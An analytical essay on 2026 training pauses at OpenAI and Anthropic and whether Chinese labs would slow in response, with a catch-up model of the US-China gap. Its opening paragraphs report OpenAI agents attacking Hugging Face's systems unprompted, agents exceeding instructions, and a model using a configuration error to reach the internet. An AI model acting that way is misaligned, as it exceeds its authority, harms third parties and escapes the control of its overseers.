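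OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI first paused training in July 2026, after the attack became public, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest AI models*, an Associated Press story by Condon (2026). In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources from frontier training to safety.

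In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the attack. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work before models became dangerously capable, but stressed that slowing down did not mean halting training. According to Qi, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed similar views. Altman had also told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

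OpenAI paused training again in late September, just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a different incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after about a week, but did not announce this until October 23. Outsiders, including Chinese competitors, could therefore have thought the pause lasted about four weeks.

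On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but disclosed that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to make its behavior more reliable. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

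A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They also said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They did not say in the essay where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

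| Company | When | What it interrupted | Known length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summer | Frontier training | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Late September | Training and testing of its most capable models | About a week |
| Anthropic | November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

### Six weeks in proportion

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Amodei's estimate, they are also rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks could determine which company in a close race releases the best model. But it is much less than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain in September, and only about a quarter of the six months Moonshot usually takes between major releases.

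The delay may also have less effect than its length suggests. Anthropic could make up some of the time in later stages of training. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power to refine them, as it might have done anyway. Another reader replied that, after so public a statement, an insider would probably expose a sham delay. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet compare its schedule with the one it would otherwise have followed.

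The other American companies did not commit to similar delays. Employees of Google and Meta signed the July petition and Musk supported Amodei, but this did not bind their companies. OpenAI complained in its essay that it increasingly had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs were keeping to the same standards, according to *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" either.

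American models meanwhile improved faster than before. OpenAI tracks progress by scoring how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. 新智元 gives the company's figures as 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023. The score fell by less than 0.10 in total before the end of 2025, then dropped in 2026 to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for a model OpenAI has not released. The American effort, *y* in Richardson's equation, may have been growing throughout the months when two companies interrupted some of their work. If so, it has only accelerated somewhat less, and there has not yet been an American slowdown for China to follow.

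### Replies from Beijing and Hong Kong

China's Foreign Ministry responded within days of Amodei's September essay. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров* (2026), summarized the reply as a refusal, saying Beijing saw no reason for a pause. But in the passage iXBT quoted, the ministry only promised open and inclusive development of AI for everyone's benefit, and did not mention speed. The ministry clearly didn't endorse a slowdown, but a stock phrase about inclusive development is weak evidence of how fast the government wants Chinese labs to go.

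The state-run *Global Times* was more hostile. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who opposed a moratorium meant to contain China's AI development and preserve American dominance. They believed the whole debate came from anxiety about China's progress.

Amodei's proposals gave them some grounds for this. The September plan included both coordination with China and continued export controls, and promised to slow AI without giving up the American lead. In the November essay, he also supported three bills as ways to restrain China, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The safety concerns weren't necessarily a pretext, since Amodei could want both to slow frontier AI and to keep the American lead. But a Chinese official reading the essays would learn that Anthropic intended to slow China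 down as well as itself.

Chinese observers were similarly suspicious of other apparent American pauses. Zhou Enlai distrusted the 1963 test ban, and Chinese hypersonics researchers distrusted the gap in American glider tests.

Gao Wen gave the most direct reply to the November essays two days after they appeared, at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. Gao, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." He opposed restrictions that would hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another" and wanted regulation to focus on making systems trustworthy. The *South China Morning Post* reported the remarks on December 3, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

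Gao's position is still compatible with rules that slow particular systems. Requiring a lab to show that a model was trustworthy before releasing it, for example, would take time. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, describes the Chinese experts as wanting innovation to continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation. They rejected the general limit on progress that Amodei and Altman were proposing more clearly than they rejected delays to a dangerous model.

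Gao is also an adviser, and the forum was an academic event run by three universities. Xinhua's report, 谢 (2026), *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, covered the opening speeches and did not mention Gao's remarks or the American proposals. One speaker it quoted, Shen Xiangyang, council chair of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said that the question about AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do. Xinhua is the government's main news agency, so the government could easily have used the report to publicize a firm rejection if it had wanted to.

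### Huawei's argument for going faster

Company leaders influence how fast Chinese labs develop models more than the Foreign Ministry does. In September, Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said that Chinese labs could not yet perceive the risks that American labs were reporting and should therefore build faster (Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese labs took this advice.

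Xu's argument has some merit, though. If dangerous behavior appears only in the most capable models, a lab that is several months behind has less of it to study. Kimi K3's weaker results at hacking fit this. But Chinese labs can also learn from what American labs publish about their accidents, including the Hugging Face attack.

If Xu is right, Chinese labs might slow down later, once their own models begin to behave as OpenAI's did. They would then appear to be following the American labs several months later, even if the American decision had not influenced them.

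Parts of the Chinese technology press took the American warnings more seriously than the *Global Times* did. 新智元 wrote that safety methods people had relied on were failing as models approached superintelligence. It also said that one company stopping alone clearly could not hold back the whole industry, and cited OpenAI's competitive losses in September. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) distinguished Anthropic's voluntary delay from OpenAI's pause, which followed a series of security incidents. It noted that OpenAI's proposal gave little detail and did not mention a role for government.

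These articles show that Chinese developers could easily learn why the American labs had slowed. A Chinese lab might also conclude from them that pausing puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals, including domestic ones, do not pause.

### What Chinese labs have done since

Chinese companies kept releasing models during the American interruptions. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, DeepSeek released a new model in September, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November. These releases are not good evidence that the companies ignored the Americans, because they must have begun most of the work earlier. A lab that has already paid to train a model has a strong reason to release it, even if it is thinking about slowing down.

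Decisions about the next models would be more informative. But people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot link American limits on distillation and computing power to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and to a delay that Moonshot fears. Neither company is known to have held back a model because American labs were holding back theirs. Moonshot's deal for newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia, since cancelled, suggests that it wanted to go faster.

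In November, Anthropic was holding back its next model while Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centers. This overlap will make later Chinese delays hard to interpret. If Chinese models are delayed in 2027, release dates alone could suggest that China followed the American slowdown, even if its labs had run short of computing power. A Chinese lab that had the chips and data for a larger model but chose to wait would be clearer evidence that China was following.

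The influence may also run the other way, with Chinese delays coming first and making the American one easier. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that American companies feel freer to slow down because they have made distillation harder and Chinese labs have begun to fall behind. This is one reader's guess, and Amodei gave safety as the reason for the delay.

Even a Chinese lab that wanted to match the American pace would have had little time to show it. By December 5, Anthropic's delay had been public for only five days. In the earlier example, a rival halves its effort and a reaction-driven program begins to fall from 60 toward 35. After six weeks it would still be at about 59.4, compared with 59.9 for the plan-driven program. Companies can change course faster than the state programs the example represents, since a chief executive can postpone a training run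 in a day. But American labs have also cut their effort by far less than half, so a matching response would be smaller.

The Chinese replies are therefore more informative than China's conduct, and they suggest that China will continue at its own speed. However, they respond to a small and uncertain slowdown by two American companies whose government says it will not slow down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal to China that it is serious. A six-week slowdown at one company does not test whether such a signal would work.

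## How far would Chinese AI advance if American labs slowed for a year or more?

American AI labs have never slowed down for a year, so any answer is a prediction. Some people expect Chinese labs to slow down too, because they would have less to copy. Others expect them to keep going, close the gap and take the lead. A few think they would speed up because they saw an opening. Even if Chinese labs slowed down without new American models to copy, they could still catch up with American labs that had stopped.

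### Less to copy

In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) made an early argument that China's AI efforts would slow if innovation slowed elsewhere. Much of China's progress came from reproducing and adjusting foreign research, so they compared the country to a cyclist riding in the slipstream of faster ones. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. They also found 17 Chinese language models built with Nvidia chips and only three built with Chinese chips.

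Part of this case is out of date, since Chinese models now trail American ones by months. But the gap may have narrowed because Chinese labs copy faster, so it doesn't show that they depend less on American labs. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation gives Chinese developers faster and larger gains than they could make alone. Once one Chinese company has absorbed those gains, others can distill from its models.

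In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, expects a slowdown by American labs to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *America First*, an essay from August 2026, goes further and suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, a slowdown in the United States might be nearly enough to slow AI everywhere, without a treaty. The essay also points out that some people make two claims that are hard to reconcile: that Chinese labs mainly copy American models, and that China would overtake the United States if American labs slowed.

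The main reply is that Chinese labs also do original work. Even *America First* credits them with several techniques that American labs now use. Chinese developers would also still have several months of existing American progress to copy after American labs stopped, so they would slow down gradually.

### Catching up and taking the lead

Speaker Johnson's objection to a moratorium assumes that China would keep going, and Qi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also said the United States must stay ahead. Sam Altman also warned the Senate in May 2023 that regulation could slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress," though he has since come to support slowing down. Some people who want a slowdown share this worry. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. *How could the US and China verifiably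 slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a slowdown by one country doesn't work.

The best argument for this view is that if China is four to eight months behind and continues at its present speed, a one-year American stop would give it more than enough time to catch up.

But Chinese labs reached their present speed while American labs were ahead of them. scaling01 suggests that catching up may be easier than leading because followers can see which direction to go. In July, scaling01 extended trend lines and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both forecasts used scores from years when American labs were moving quickly, so neither shows how fast Chinese labs would advance if American labs slowed.

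Parrack argues instead that the United States could tolerate losing its lead for a while. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American lab could then match the Chinese lab's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security.

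This reply depends on American labs being able to restart in time and on China not concentrating its chips in one place. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that a country with less total compute can still devote enough to a few important projects to train competitive models. The shortage mainly limits how many such models it can train at once and how widely it can use them.

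### Seeing an opening

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that whether China races or holds back will depend partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is progressing and how hard it thinks catching up would be. A long American pause would make catching up look easier, and Beijing could respond by moving chips and money from ordinary uses of AI to frontier training.

The leading Chinese labs couldn't get more chips just by wanting to go faster, however, and they already seem to be using nearly all they can get. The government also has other priorities. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that policy and industry constraints push Chinese developers toward goals other than the frontier.

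Some people argue that a large American lead would alarm Beijing, which would then make chip independence its top priority and catch up sooner. By that reasoning, an American slowdown might reassure Beijing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes this argument and rejects it as too clever, but suggests that American concern about safety could strengthen people in China who share that concern. Nobody has measured any of these effects, and they could partly cancel out.

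### A simple catch-up model

A small model can show how much these disagreements matter. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Let *G* be the gap in months, and let American labs normally make one month of progress per month. Chinese labs then progress at a speed of

o + sG

where *o* is independent progress, the speed they could manage with nobody ahead. The coefficient *s* is spillover, the extra speed they gain for each month they are behind. It includes everything they learn from American labs, from distillation to seeing which ideas work. Richardson's equation describes effort, while this one describes results. A Chinese lab with a low *o* would slow down after an American stop even if nobody there had decided to ease off.

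The gap holds steady when Chinese progress equals American progress, so that *o* + *sG* = 1. If the steady gap is eight months, *s* must equal (1 − *o*)/8. An *o* of 0.9 goes with an *s* of 0.0125, and an *o* of 0.1 with an *s* of 0.1125. Both pairs produce the same gap, as does every pair in between, so the gap alone can't show how dependent Chinese labs are.

If American progress stops completely, the gap closes after (1/*s*) × ln(1 + 8*s*/*o*) months, where ln is the natural logarithm. If *o* is 0.5, this is 16 × ln 2, or about 11 months. China then has nobody to learn from and continues at speed *o*.

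| | o = 0.9 | o = 0.5 | o = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover, *s* | 0.0125 | 0.0625 | 0.1125 |
| Gap after a six-week stop | 6.6 months | 6.7 months | 6.7 months |
| China draws level after | 8 months | 11 months | 20 months |
| Position after a one-year stop | China 3.2 months ahead | China 0.5 months ahead | China 1.4 months behind |
| Position after a two-year stop | China 14 months ahead | China 6.5 months ahead | China 0.4 months ahead |
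| Gap after a year at half speed | 2.4 months | 3.8 months | 4.7 months |

China eventually catches up in all three cases, even when nine-tenths of its current speed comes from spillover. People who expect Chinese labs to slow down and people who expect them to catch up could therefore both be right. The value of *o* matters most after China catches up. Depending on that value, China's lead two years into a stop ranges from less than two weeks to 14 months.

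If American labs slowed to half speed for a year instead of stopping, they would still be ahead in all three cases. With an *o* of 0.1, they could continue at half speed indefinitely, and the gap would settle at about 3.6 months.

If Chinese leaders saw an opportunity and moved resources to frontier labs, *o* would rise. If it rose from 0.5 to 0.7 at the start of an American stop, China would catch up in just under nine months instead of 11.

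### Evidence that could reveal independent progress

Outsiders would learn almost nothing from a short pause, because after six weeks the three gaps differ by about a tenth of a month, and public tests can't measure gaps nearly that precisely.

The crackdown on distillation is more promising, because it reduces spillover while American labs keep moving. If it halved *s*, the gap would grow after a year from eight months to 8.6 with *o* at 0.9, 10.5 with *o* at 0.5 and 11.9 with *o* at 0.1. But *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Chinese labs as under pressure from export controls too. Less access to chips reduces *o*, so a growing gap could come from either the crackdown or the export controls.

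tilmanr and Schaeffer propose estimating what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, starting from their division between homegrown and US-derived capabilities. They include training environments bought from American suppliers and the help Chinese researchers get from American models. Their division doesn't quite match *o* and *s*, though. Smuggled Nvidia chips are American, but they would keep working if American labs paused, so for this purpose they belong in *o*.

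*America First* suggests measuring what share of each foreign model's abilities comes from public American models. A Chinese lab could estimate part of this by training two otherwise identical small models, one with American models' outputs and one without. The comparison would measure the gain from distillation but not the benefit of knowing that an approach works. Tracking fields in which Chinese labs are ahead would also help, since steady progress there would be hard to explain by copying.

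### What the model leaves out

The model keeps *o* constant, but a shortage of compute could lower it over time. RAND notes that training has grown from two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025. If that growth continues, export controls could hurt Chinese labs more as they reach the frontier and need the largest clusters. But better methods reduce the compute needed to match a frontier that is standing still.

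AI that speeds up AI research could instead raise *o* as Chinese labs caught up, because each step toward the American level would give them a better research tool. American labs would also gain once they resumed, and probably by more, because they can run more AI researchers and experiments.

Because of this feedback, the length of an American delay is also a poor measure of its effect. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks the true effect is slightly larger. The complete stop in the table would be far more drastic than anything American labs have done.

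Secrecy would change *s*. American labs might share less during a pause, or use the time to secure their models and research. A successful theft would have the opposite effect, but it would cause a sudden jump that a smooth equation can't describe. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

American labs could slow their releases without slowing their progress. If they stopped releasing models but continued at full speed internally, Chinese labs with an *o* of 0.5 would match the last public model after 11 months. The two sides would then look equal to outsiders, but the real gap would have grown to 11 months, assuming that American labs had no unreleased models at the start and that nothing leaked. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, warns that automated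 research could widen the difference between internal and public models, which would make outsiders more likely to misjudge the gap.

The amount of AI progress made in a month changes over time. *On Kimi K3* estimates that Moonshot's model was about six months behind in July, but adds that "the months are denser now" because more progress fits into each one. Chinese labs might therefore need longer to cover a six-month gap from 2026 than one from 2023.

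### How far the older programs carry over

China's older technology programs are better evidence of whether its leaders would choose to ease off than of how fast its AI labs could advance alone. The hydrogen bomb designers found almost nothing useful in foreign publications, so apart from knowing that such a bomb was possible, they had almost no American help to lose. AI companies sell access to their models, and a competitor can learn from a model by asking it thousands of questions. A Chinese AI lab could therefore be as persistent as the bomb designers and still slow down if the leading American labs stopped.

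Private companies may also be less persistent than the state. Chinese leaders kept the atomic bomb project going through a famine, but Z.ai and Moonshot need investors and customers. Alibaba and Baidu gave up their quantum laboratories while state-backed ones continued. An American pause could make investors less willing to fund huge training runs, but it could also attract them to Chinese labs that had a chance to lead. To step in, the state would have to give frontier models chips it wanted for other uses.

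AI develops much faster than most of the older programs did. Almost six years passed between successful flights of the American gliders, long enough for China to build a weapon. A one-year AI pause would cover only two of Moonshot's usual major release cycles. Companies could change course several times in that year, while the current five-year plan runs until 2030. Leaders can speed up a program without changing the written plan, as Xi did with nuclear weapons, but a new chip factory would probably not be ready before the pause ended.

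Dependence on foreign hardware has closer precedents. Soviet advisers left before the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was finished, and American controls cut Huawei off from the factories that made its best chips. In both cases China continued the work but lost time. These episodes suggest that Washington can slow Chinese AI by withholding equipment, but they don't show that China would slow down because American labs had done so.

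### Proposals that depend on China's reaction

Lifland recommends an early pause, after which the United States would try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. The plan doesn't depend on Chinese labs pausing too, but the American lead must last until the talks succeed or fail.

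The catch-up model gives a rough estimate of how long the United States could stop completely and still keep a lead of at least two months: about six months with an *o* of 0.9, seven and a half with 0.5, and ten with 0.1. The range is narrow because Chinese labs would still have plenty to copy at first. Six to ten months is little time to reach a major agreement, and in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping deal to slow AI unlikely, though narrower cooperation may be possible.

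The AI Futures Project has also proposed measures short of a full pause. Lifland and colleagues suggest, for example, making companies wait nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies disclose how they use their compute and cap the share spent on making models more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe and want to use the year to set up a more durable policy. A partial slowdown would shrink the American lead more slowly than a pause, which leaves more time to see how China reacts.

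In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) expect China to reject any agreement that would leave it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal in which it would give up throttling in return for a slowdown on both sides. Their proposal assumes that Chinese labs wouldn't slow down enough on their own and that the threat would persuade Beijing to accept.

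The second assumption is more doubtful. China responded to chip controls by spending more on its own industry, and a new American threat could make independence from the United States look even more valuable. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues for keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had already warned that such talks could become another way to contain China, and a threat of throttling would seem to confirm that warning.

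Other proposals are meant to extend the American lead rather than rely on Chinese restraint. Anthropic and IFP both want tighter controls on chips and action against distillation. Which of these would help more during an American stop depends on *o*. With an *o* of 0.5, halving spillover would delay China's catching up by only two months, from 11 months to 13, while halving independent progress would delay it to nearly 18. With an *o* of 0.1, action against distillation would help more, because halving spillover would add about ten months and halving independent progress about six.

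These figures assume that the controls hold. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes American policy as facing a choice between enforcing chip controls strictly and trading them away in deals with Beijing. If Washington allowed more chip sales to China while American labs were slowing down, *o* would rise when the American lead was already vulnerable.
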